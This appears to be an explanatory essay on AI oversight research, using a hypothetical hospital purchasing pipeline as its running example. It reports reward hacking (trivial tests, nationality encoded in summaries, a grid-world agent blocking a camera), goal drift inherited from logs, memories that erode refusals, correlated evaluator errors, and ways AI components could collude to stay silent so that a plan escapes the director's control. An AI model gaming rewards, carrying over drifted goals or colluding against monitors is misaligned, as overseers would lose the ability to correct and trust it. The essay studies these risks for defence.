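Suppose the hospital's proposer can recommend a new form on which wards report a shortage only when they have completely run out. Introducing it uses 1 point of staff time this quarter. Next quarter's recorded result is then 5, because most shortages never reach the log.

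| Course | This quarter | Next quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the new form | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Order supplies as usual | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under training on results, the form scores 4 and ordinary ordering scores 2. If next quarter's points count for only a fraction γ of their value, the form still wins whenever −1 + 5γ exceeds 1 + γ, which happens when γ is above one half. MONA sets γ to zero. If the overseer sees no later benefit in either course, she leaves the first-quarter scores as they are, and ordinary ordering wins by 1 to −1. She doesn't have to recognise the form as a trick, as long as she sees no reason to give it extra points.

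The protection fails if she approves the first step by mistake. For example, she might read in the plan that a shorter form will save nurses' time and credit the form with 3 points of future benefit. The form would then score 2 and beat ordinary ordering, as it would with any credit above 2. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the incentive to influence the overseer's present opinion remains.

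Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Across ten training runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA had lower recorded scores, but its code did better on hidden tests.

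In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it 100% of the time. Over five runs, ordinary training produced higher scores than should have been possible without using nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mention of it. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, making a Welsh applicant's finances seem sound and an English applicant's identical finances seem doubtful. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

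The third was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole for 1 point. A camera ended the game when it detected this. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with the result that a frozen copy of the decision-maker reached from each summary. The hidden signals came back, even though the model was still trained to look only one step ahead. In the same way, an evaluator trained on the hospital's log could bring back the shortage form. It might learn that shorter forms tend to precede good quarters and rate them highly without anyone knowing why. Auditors' judgements are safer to learn from, although auditors who ignored results altogether would know less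 about what works.

MONA lowers performance, because a system can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move if it had been trained with MONA. In the grid world, looking further ahead made cheating more common but also tended to improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could usually detect and patch.

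The method also doesn't prevent a trick that fits inside one step, such as code that lists the expected answers. A quarterly purchasing plan is a very large step by this standard, large enough to include both the new form and the savings it makes possible. So the group would have to approve and train on much smaller pieces. Removing an incentive from training also doesn't remove a goal the model already has, so a proposer that started out as a mesa-optimizer might still look ahead.

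### How later results get back in

Even if no proposer learns from next quarter's results, whoever chooses between proposers may use those results to choose. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can change the inputs they later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away the readers who are hard to predict. Such an incentive is hidden when the system learns as if the incentive didn't exist.

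One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round, so a learner that counts only the present reward should always defect, and some simple algorithms did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners now cooperated, although each still counted only its present reward, because the later rewards affected which learners were copied. In a simulated news service, the same method made readers' interests shift earlier, faster and further.

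The hospital group would build such an outer loop if each of its twenty hospitals trained a proposer on approval alone and head office replaced the worst performers every year with copies of the best. If a few overseers had mistakenly approved the shortage form, the proposers that recommended it would have the best records, so head office would copy them. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from its own changes. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. More directly, head office could choose proposers by auditing their individual plans and ignore their recorded results.

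## Can a goal persist across plan cycles when no component holds it?

If the hospital group stopped training its models and replaced all of them every January, its purchasing could still keep the same priorities for years, because the new models would read the old log, adapt the old plans and work within contracts the old models had negotiated. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, calls the capacity of stored material to shape behaviour in a later context "reusable influence". If a goal persisted this way, no model or person in the pipeline would need to hold it for more than a quarter.

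### What carries over

The pipeline can carry over knowledge, such as which vendors deliver late. It can also carry over a goal, such as a preference for low prices, or something that protects the goal, such as a penalty for leaving a cheap vendor. Most carriers can hold all three:

| Carrier | Knowledge | Goal | Protection for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and memory | Past prices and shortages | Years of praise for savings | A note blaming a shortage on the last change of vendor |
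| Plan templates | The steps for placing an order | A first section that ranks vendors by price | A clause that renews the plan by default |
| Standing prompts | The dates of the budget cycle | "Spend less than last year" | A rule that the cost evaluator must approve changes to the prompt |
| Evaluators' precedents | Examples of unsafe plans | High scores for cheap plans | Low scores for plans unlike earlier ones |
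| Contracts and budgets | Agreed prices | A commitment to the cheapest vendor | Exit penalties |

Material can also move from one column to another. The log might record that the distant vendor was cheapest last year. A proposer summarises this as "prefer the distant vendor", and later somebody adds a rule that any plan dropping that vendor needs an extra review. Each step is reasonable, but together they turn a fact into a goal and then protect that goal. Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate material can become unsafe when a system reuses it more widely than its original purpose justified, so they separate permission to store something from authority to act on it. The log can then keep the price comparison without any proposer treating it as an instruction.

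### A clause that helps a plan survive

Suppose the group runs several hundred supply plans at once. Each quarter it renews some and drops the rest, and the proposers fill each gap by copying a renewed plan and changing the details. At the start, 5% of the plans contain a clause that continues the plan unless somebody objects by a certain date. Busy people miss dates, so the group renews these plans 1.2 times as often as the others. If p is the share of plans with the clause, the share in the next quarter is

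1.2p ÷ (1.2p + 1 − p)

Each quarter therefore multiplies the ratio of plans with the clause to plans without it by 1.2. The ratio starts at 5 to 95, or 0.053. After ten quarters it is 0.053 × 1.2¹⁰ = 0.33, so 25% of plans have the clause. After twenty quarters it is 2.0, and 67% of plans have the clause.

Nobody intended this, and no component prefers plans with the clause. The director might not notice for some time, because the share of such plans rises by less than one percentage point in the first quarter. It grows fastest, by 4.5 points a quarter, when about half the plans have the clause.

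The result depends on three assumptions: new plans inherit the clause from old ones, the clause keeps its advantage, and nobody removes it. Changing the first or the last makes a large difference:

| What happens each quarter | Share after 10 quarters | Share after 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers fill gaps by copying renewed plans | 25% | 67% |
| The same, but reviewers strike the clause from one in ten of the plans that have it | 9% | 16% |
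| The same, but reviewers strike it from one in five | 3% | 2% |
| The group renews 80% of the plans without the clause, and proposers write new plans to fill the gaps | 11% | 15% |
| Proposers write every plan from scratch | 5% | 5% |

The last two rows assume that 5% of newly written plans contain the clause. Clearing all state each quarter holds the share at 5%, because no plan survives, with or without the clause. Reviewers who keep the old plans can also stop the share from growing if they catch more than one in six of the clauses each quarter.

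The clause can spread a preference about what to buy even though it doesn't contain one. Suppose every plan with the clause favours cheap vendors, and so do half of the others. The share of plans that favour cheap vendors then rises from 52.5% to 83% over twenty quarters. The group would appear to pursue low prices more and more consistently, although nobody had decided that price should matter more.

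### Agents that inherit a goal from a log

The renewal model shows that a goal can persist through copying, but it doesn't show that language models copy goals from what they read. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied a closely related problem, goal drift, which is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. The agents managed a simulated investment fund, with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. In one setting, Arike and colleagues instructed the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Over the next ten trading quarters, they measured whether the agent bought low-emission stocks and sold the ones it had bought for profit.

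All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly even after 64. The agents consistently drifted more by failing to sell old holdings than by making wrong purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no wrong purchases but kept more of its old holdings the longer the profit phase had lasted. A hospital pipeline that drifted this way would write new contracts that fit the new goal but leave the old ones running.

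Arike and colleagues then tried to find what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift fell sharply in most cases, so the length of the record explained little. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past actions with random text, drift rose with the number of these examples. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of behaviour in their records, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

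Newer models resist drift much better on their own, but not always when they take over another agent's work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation, with profit as the assigned goal and messages pressing the agent to care about emissions. Every model tested except GPT-4o mini stuck to profit for thirty quarters. When the newer models continued a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

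This is close to what happens when the hospital group replaces its models in January. The new models have no history of their own, but they can read in the log how their predecessors behaved. In a further test, the instructions made cutting emissions a temporary goal before returning to profit, and newer models again took over from GPT-4o mini. After the longer of two temporary phases, most of them identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

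Menon and colleagues also tested something very like the director's April prompt. After the agent had pursued profit for fifteen quarters, they rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal and left the rest of its record unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. Drexler's argument that people can redirect a planner with a new prompt therefore held for only some of these models when they read the old record alongside the new prompt.

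The effect also depends on the task. When models had to order the queue in a simulated emergency room, most recovered fully after taking over a record that contained drift. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they did not test this explanation. Each trading experiment used only ten random variations, and the drifting record that models inherited in the thirty-quarter test came from a single run.

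Drift doesn't always come from a carried-over goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with an instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments supporting the opposite value. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed an instruction to favour speed, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. It hardly ever drifted when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The accumulated comments seem to have strengthened a preference the model already had. Replacing the model might therefore have helped in this case, while the hospital would do better to change the log.

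Gradual drift is hard to catch at any single step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to drift building up from actions that each look plausible. The director could approve every quarter's plan on its merits and see the change only by comparing this year's plans with those from three years ago.

### When agents edit their own memory

In the drift experiments, the record only grew, but many newer agents store memories selectively. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a common design in which an agent stores episodes that received good feedback and later retrieves those that resemble its current task. This design adds selection to inheritance, much as the hospital's renewals do.

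Shao and colleagues saw refusals fall steeply in their experiment with an optimized workflow, and they found a similar fall with memory alone. They let an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with its notes available. The model's parameters did not change, and the software problems were ordinary programming work.

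They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it began to fail the tests. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This habit came from one well-rated episode, whereas the renewal clause needs years to spread.

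In a larger set of tests, Shao and colleagues gave seven models hand-written memories of past successes and failures in sales, service, medicine and finance. Several leading models chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without memories, none of the models made this kind of choice. The tests made the misleading pattern easy to find, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but the comparison shows that the memories caused the behaviour.

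Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tested nine models with misleading memories and faulty tool results, also found that safety instructions gave limited protection. Correcting the memory itself worked better, and biased user feedback made the problem worse over time. For the hospital group, these results favour editing the log over adding a warning to the prompt.

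### Processes that outlast their members

A goal can also persist outside anything the models read. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to run to completion no matter who carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

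Critch is mainly concerned with economies. In one of his stories, companies use AI to automate their management, and firms that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another and need people less and less, until they use up resources that humans need to survive. In another version, companies automate engineering before management, and the result is the same. Critch thinks competitive pressure acts as a control loop in both stories, pushing the economy back towards faster production whenever a company slows down. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would leave that loop in place.

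The hospital group could have a control loop too. Suppose head office sets each year's budget at 98% of what the group spent the year before. Cheaper purchasing one year then shrinks the next year's budget, which rules out the more expensive plans. Even if the group spends its full budget every year, it has 18% less after ten years. If the director replaced every model, emptied the log and rewrote the prompts, the plans would still be cheap. To change the goal, she would have to persuade head office to change its rule.

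This kind of persistence is stronger than the renewal model's. In that model, if she struck the clause from every plan, it could return only through newly written plans and would take years to spread again. The budget rule starts to restore the old behaviour the following year.

Critch avoids calling such processes agents because he thinks the term would confuse more than it explains. For readers who do want to use it, he informally defines such an agent as one whose boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and which tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The budget process fits that description. It has a persistent direction and some resistance to change, but it doesn't search for plans and couldn't invent a way around a new budget rule. Such processes can also be useful, since the routines that keep reliable organisations safe persist through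 changes of staff too.

### Natural selection and breeding

The renewal model is a small case of natural selection, which can occur outside biology because it requires only that things vary, that copies resemble their originals, and that some variants leave more copies than others. A broader argument applies the same logic to AI development as a whole. Companies and armies compete, so they hand more decisions to AI systems and drop human checks that seem to add only delay. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and will sometimes do better. Over many generations, the most successful systems would then be those that spread in ways that harm people, for instance by making themselves hard to remove from essential services. They would not need to intend this, just as a lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring whether or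 not it understands why.

Drexler's comparison with domestic animals assumes instead that people select for usefulness. This argument and the one from natural selection can both apply to the same pipeline. When the director reads a plan and renews it because it served the wards, she selects for usefulness, as a breeder does. A plan that continues because nobody objected in time survives for a reason unrelated to its usefulness. The argument from natural selection is therefore strongest for whatever people renew without review, and they tend to renew more this way as they come to trust a pipeline.

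The argument also depends on many generations and fairly faithful copying. Quarterly planning produces only forty generations in a decade, and proposers may change a plan substantially when they adapt it. An automated pipeline that revised its own templates every hour would reach forty generations in less than two days.

Selection can even produce slow resistance to correction. Suppose the director bans the renewal clause, but 1% of the plans contain a different wording with the same effect. With the same 1.2 advantage, the new wording would take about 25 quarters to reach half of the plans under blind selection, so she would have years to respond. She might not have that long if the proposers learned from her corrections, because a language model that read her reasons for rejecting the old clause could write a substitute by the next quarter.

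### Corporations, ant colonies and selves

One objection to Drexler is that systems made of many parts often defend their goals very well. Totalitarian regimes, corporations and ant colonies can all be hard to redirect, so dividing a system into parts doesn't guarantee that its goal will be easy to change.

The objection is right about that, but ant colonies and corporations have causes of persistence that a new pipeline lacks. Evolution shaped ants to keep their colonies alive, and *The Resource Frame* says AI systems don't share that history. A corporation employs people who have selves to protect and would lose their jobs if it changed course. By contrast, a proposer that writes one plan and stops loses nothing when the director replaces it.

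The pipeline does share other causes of persistence with a corporation. Precedents, budgets and long contracts can keep a firm on the same course after everyone who chose it has left. Drexler's distinction between continuing knowledge and a continuing self leaves these out, because a contract is neither. The drift experiments also suggest that a goal can persist without a self, since models with no stake in the old goal still continued it from a record.

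Clearing the carried-over state would remove much of this persistence, but it would also remove knowledge that the group needs. The group could instead keep the records of prices and deliveries, delete the praise and the standing advice, and have proposers write new templates every few quarters. But if the director deletes a misleading entry from the log, a template based on it may remain, along with an evaluator's example based on that template. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether existing methods can repair such derived material, or whether the problem returns when the system resumes learning. A tester can show that an old goal can persist by finding a single route, but a successful repair has to deal with every place where the goal might become active again.

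The director can't delete contracts, so they need a different remedy. She can limit new ones to a year and refuse automatic renewal, but a five-year agreement the group has already signed will run its full term unless the group pays to end it early.

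## How independent must proposers and evaluators be?

Even with a clean log and new templates, the hospital group relies on its evaluators to catch its proposers' mistakes. If one language model fills both roles, they may not be independent. For example, a model that doesn't know a certain dialysis solution must not freeze might propose storing it in an unheated shed, then find nothing wrong with the plan when acting as the safety evaluator. Two different models could also miss the problem, either because both learned from the same manuals or because the fact is hard to find.

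### Two evaluators and one bad plan

Suppose each of two evaluators misses a fraction p of bad plans. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, so that each evaluator's result has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The correlation of their errors is then

r = [P(both miss) − p²] ÷ [p(1 − p)]

and rearranging this gives

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two evaluators each miss 10% of bad plans and their misses are independent, they both miss 1% of them. If the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, because the second evaluator misses 55% of the bad plans that the first one missed. The formula also covers a proposer and an evaluator, if p is how often each makes a particular mistake.

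Correlation between evaluators' errors matters more as the evaluators improve. If two evaluators each miss 1% of bad plans and their errors are independent, both miss one bad plan in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about one in 200, or about fifty times as many.

Selection makes the problem worse because the software searches the whole batch for plans that pass. Suppose one plan in a hundred has a flaw that puts it in first place unless an evaluator catches it, and each evaluator misses 10% of such plans. In a batch of 1,000, at least one flawed plan gets past two independent evaluators about 10% of the time. If the evaluators' misses are correlated at r = 0.5, this rises to 42%.

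When the pipeline averages scores, correlation reduces the number of evaluators that it effectively has. If each score has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n scores has error variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

An average of m independent scores has error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

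| Correlation r | Both of two evaluators miss (p = 0.1) | Ten evaluators count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

If r is the correlation between evaluators, adding more of them can never provide the value of more than 1/r independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.5, a director with a thousand evaluators gets no more value than two independent ones would provide.

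### Independent programmers with the same bugs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

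Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when independence would predict about two. The correlation between those two programs was only 0.22, so when failures are rare, even a modest correlation can make joint failures much more common.

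Some of the shared bugs came from gaps in the students' mathematics. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for 0 but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They did not think the specification was to blame.

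That explanation alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose four in five bad purchasing plans have obvious flaws that every evaluator catches, while the fifth has a subtle flaw that each evaluator independently has an even chance of missing. Each evaluator then misses 10% of bad plans, and two evaluators both miss the same plan in 5% of cases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). This gives r = 0.44, even if the evaluators share no training data, code or developer. To reduce r to zero, the director would need evaluators that have trouble spotting different flaws.

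The 1986 experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method has attracted new interest because language models write code cheaply. Programs from several language models may be even less independent than the programs the 27 students wrote.

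### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

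These percentages measure which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong, so they are not values of r. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, and sometimes the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, however, compared with the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong.

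Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to scoring a plan. They then subtracted the human ratings from each model's ratings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' errors overlap, because any error in a human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

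More accurate models shared more errors in all three of Kim and colleagues' datasets, even after accounting for developer, so using better models does not solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Without this correction, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would look alike, because they would agree on at least 81% of questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

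More accurate evaluators can still be worth having even if their misses are more correlated. If two evaluators each miss 10% of bad plans and r is 0.4, both miss the same 4.6% of them. If better models halve the individual miss rate but raise r to 0.6, both miss 3.1%. The director is better off, but if r had stayed at 0.4, both would miss only 2.2%.

More recent measurements confirm that models from different developers are not necessarily independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected open-ended answers from 38 models and used a compression program to compare them. Two answers share a lot of structure if, compressed together, they take up little more space than one compressed alone. Tieman and Markou removed the similarity due to letter frequencies, then tested whether the remaining similarity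 predicted shared mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

Less similar models had moderately less correlated failure. The least similar band of model pairs had 48% less than the most similar band, after a correction for how tempting each question's wrong answers were, but those pairs still shared more mistakes than chance would predict. Correlated failure was almost the same for pairs whose answers were close in meaning and pairs whose answers were far apart. A director might therefore choose two evaluators because they phrase their objections very differently, or even object to different things, and still find that they miss the same flaws.

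### How many judges a panel is worth

Two studies from 2026 calculated how many independent judges a whole panel is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language-model judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 29% of items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. Independent judges would all be wrong on less than 0.1%. Much of this came from a shared tendency to label items as contradictions when they weren't. That error made up about half of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong, although only 16.5% of items were contradictions.

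*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence. Its ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges on its main dataset, and to 3.36 and 2.89 on two others.

The hospital director can measure r for her own evaluators by mixing plans with known flaws into the quarterly batch. Suppose she inserts 200 such plans and each of two evaluators misses 20. If their errors were independent, about two plans would get past both. If eleven do, r is 0.5. The result applies only to the kinds of flaw she thought of inserting, and it is a poor guide to the rare flaws that strong selection tends to find.

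### Judges that favour similar work

Similar models can miss each other's errors because they share blind spots. A model acting as judge may also give higher scores to work that resembles its own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models favoured their own text and linked this to the models' ability to recognise it.

Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that make mistakes like theirs, so using a different model as judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. A judge's scores rose with its similarity to the model it was judging, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65,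 depending on the judge. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family as correct, but only 67% of those from a large Llama model. The Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

This favouritism may come from the judge's own errors rather than a preference for particular models. A judge that gets a question wrong will tend to accept the same wrong answer from another model, and Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. The judges also underrated more accurate models. A weak evaluator might therefore reject a proposer's best plans because it can't recognise the right answer to a question it would get wrong.

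*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) tried to separate the two causes by comparing models with others of similar ability. This removed nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, seven of eleven models still significantly preferred their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference was stronger when a judge recognised its own output, especially for code. It persisted on code even when the judge found its own answers and other models' answers equally predictable.

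A model's name seems to affect an evaluator's scores much less than its text does. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok scored plans for defending computer networks, some of which carried the judge's own name. Across 108 comparisons, the average and median change in score were zero, although ChatGPT and Claude gave slightly higher average scores to plans with their own names. Removing authors' names from the hospital's plans would therefore probably do little, because an evaluator could still respond to the style or to mistakes it shares with the author.

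### Shared mistakes and collusion

Components collude when they cooperate towards an end that their separation was meant to prevent. For example, a safety evaluator colludes if it recognises that a plan would take control away from the director and stays silent so that the plan succeeds. Two evaluators that both overlook expired stock are not colluding, because they make the same mistake without cooperating.

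The value of r on ordinary mistakes doesn't establish whether components would collude, since even those that share few errors could decide to protect each other. Test plans are also less useful for detecting collusion than for detecting ordinary mistakes, because a component that intended to collude could report every harmless flaw and stay silent only when the stakes were real.

Drexler argued in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that designers can make collusion fragile even among superintelligent systems. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar components that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and all know that these conditions hold. It becomes harder when there are many components with different training, information and objectives, when communication is limited, when decisions are one-off, and when a single defector can expose the scheme.

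Suppose a deceptive plan fails if any critic reports it, and each critic has a 30% chance of doing so. Five independent critics would let it through 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten would let it through 3% of the time. If all ten always made the same decision, they would let it through 70% of the time, as a single critic would. Diversity therefore matters as much to Drexler's argument as the number of critics.

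Good engineering would often produce these conditions anyway. Designers use several proposers to get better plans and varied critics to catch more errors, and they usually give each component only the information its task needs. As in his wider case for open agencies, Drexler claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion.

### Why rivals might still cooperate

Critics reply that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect people to get them to betray one another. The systems could cooperate even if their goals differed. Suppose two components want control of the hospital group's money for incompatible purposes, and each values getting it at 1 and everything else at 0. They could stay silent until the director lost control and then toss a coin for the money, which would give each an expected value of 0.5. If they exposed each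 other and the director replaced them both, each would get 0.

Only extreme rivalry prevents this bargain. If each component counted the other's victory as −1, the coin toss would be worth 0, no better than being replaced. The critics doubt that anyone can build systems with such exactly opposed goals. But the director can also change the payoffs by rewarding the component that exposes the plan. In a group of twenty, if each component independently has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all nineteen of a component's peers stay silent is only 38%. A reward for speaking first could then look attractive.

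This calculation assumes that the components decide independently. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* gives an argument that they might not, because reasoners differ in their mistakes and so think more alike as they improve. The paper describes this argument as plausible but unnecessary to its case. The finding that more accurate models share more errors is consistent with the argument but is weak evidence for it, since those models were answering test questions rather than deciding whether to betray one another.

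Copies of one model are the hardest case for Drexler. Two copies that receive the same information will reason in much the same way, so each can infer that the other will probably make the same choice. If they are certain to match, either both will report the plan or both will stay silent. Copies that prefer joint silence can then choose it without communicating, so limiting communication would not prevent it. If the group of twenty were all copies, the chance that all the others stay silent if one does would rise from 38% to nearly 100%.

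Drexler accepts that copies need special care and says that, for some purposes, a pipeline should count any number of them as one source of information. Some safeguards still work against copies, which can't coordinate using a fact that only one of them has seen or time their actions together without a shared clock. The director's staff could also run a saved copy many times with different inputs to see when it stays silent. But Drexler mainly recommends avoiding copies in roles that are supposed to check each other. One critic replied that collusion between copies is reasonably likely and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

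Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they share knowledge about how other AI systems are likely to behave. One reader who found Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups still expected two extremely capable systems to collude if they faced each other without constraints. Another objection is that a system trained to detect deception has to think about deception and other minds, subjects its designers might prefer it to know little about.

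Much of this dispute depends on whether the components have goals that collusion would serve. An evaluator that only rates the plan it is given gains nothing if the director loses control next year, though it could still give the same wrong rating as its copies.

### Which differences help most

The evidence is strongest for differences that researchers can measure across many existing models. It is weaker for some differences that may help more.

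| Difference between roles | Evidence | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Base model | Strongest: hundreds of models compared by Kim and colleagues, 703 pairs by Tieman and Markou | Moderate |
| 2. Developer | Strong: the same large comparisons | Small, and unclear for résumé ratings |
| 3. Information | Limited: Zhou's tests of judges that answer before they compare | Very large in mathematics, mixed in programming |
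| 4. Incentives | Limited: a few experiments in which roles had shared or separate rewards | Better checking, but uncertain effects on reporting |
| 5. Human members | Indirect: people's creative answers vary more than models' answers | Unknown for plans |
| 6. Training data | Weakest: none of these comparisons varied it alone | Unknown |

Changing both the developer and the base model has a limited effect on shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to how often two models made the same mistake when both were wrong, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. A pair of average accuracy that shared neither still made the same mistake in about 40% of these cases, compared with 13% by chance. On these figures, switching from a pair that shares both to one that shares neither would leave about two thirds of the above-chance agreement.

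New information can expose a flaw that every model would otherwise miss. A safety evaluator from another developer may accept a plan's stock totals, as the proposer did, but an evaluator that can read the warehouse's expiry dates can check whether the stock has expired. It must get these dates from the warehouse, not from the proposer's summary.

Human members would help most where their knowledge differs from the models', for example when a nurse knows that a ward always runs short in August. A human who reads only the evaluators' summaries loses much of that advantage. Separate incentives help more against collusion than against blind spots. A critic that earns credit for finding flaws has a reason to report them, but the credit doesn't help it recognise them.

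If the director could make only one change, she should probably give the safety evaluator records that the proposers can't edit, even though there is more evidence for changing its model. If the evaluator were a copy of the proposer, she would still want a different model, because both could misread the same record.

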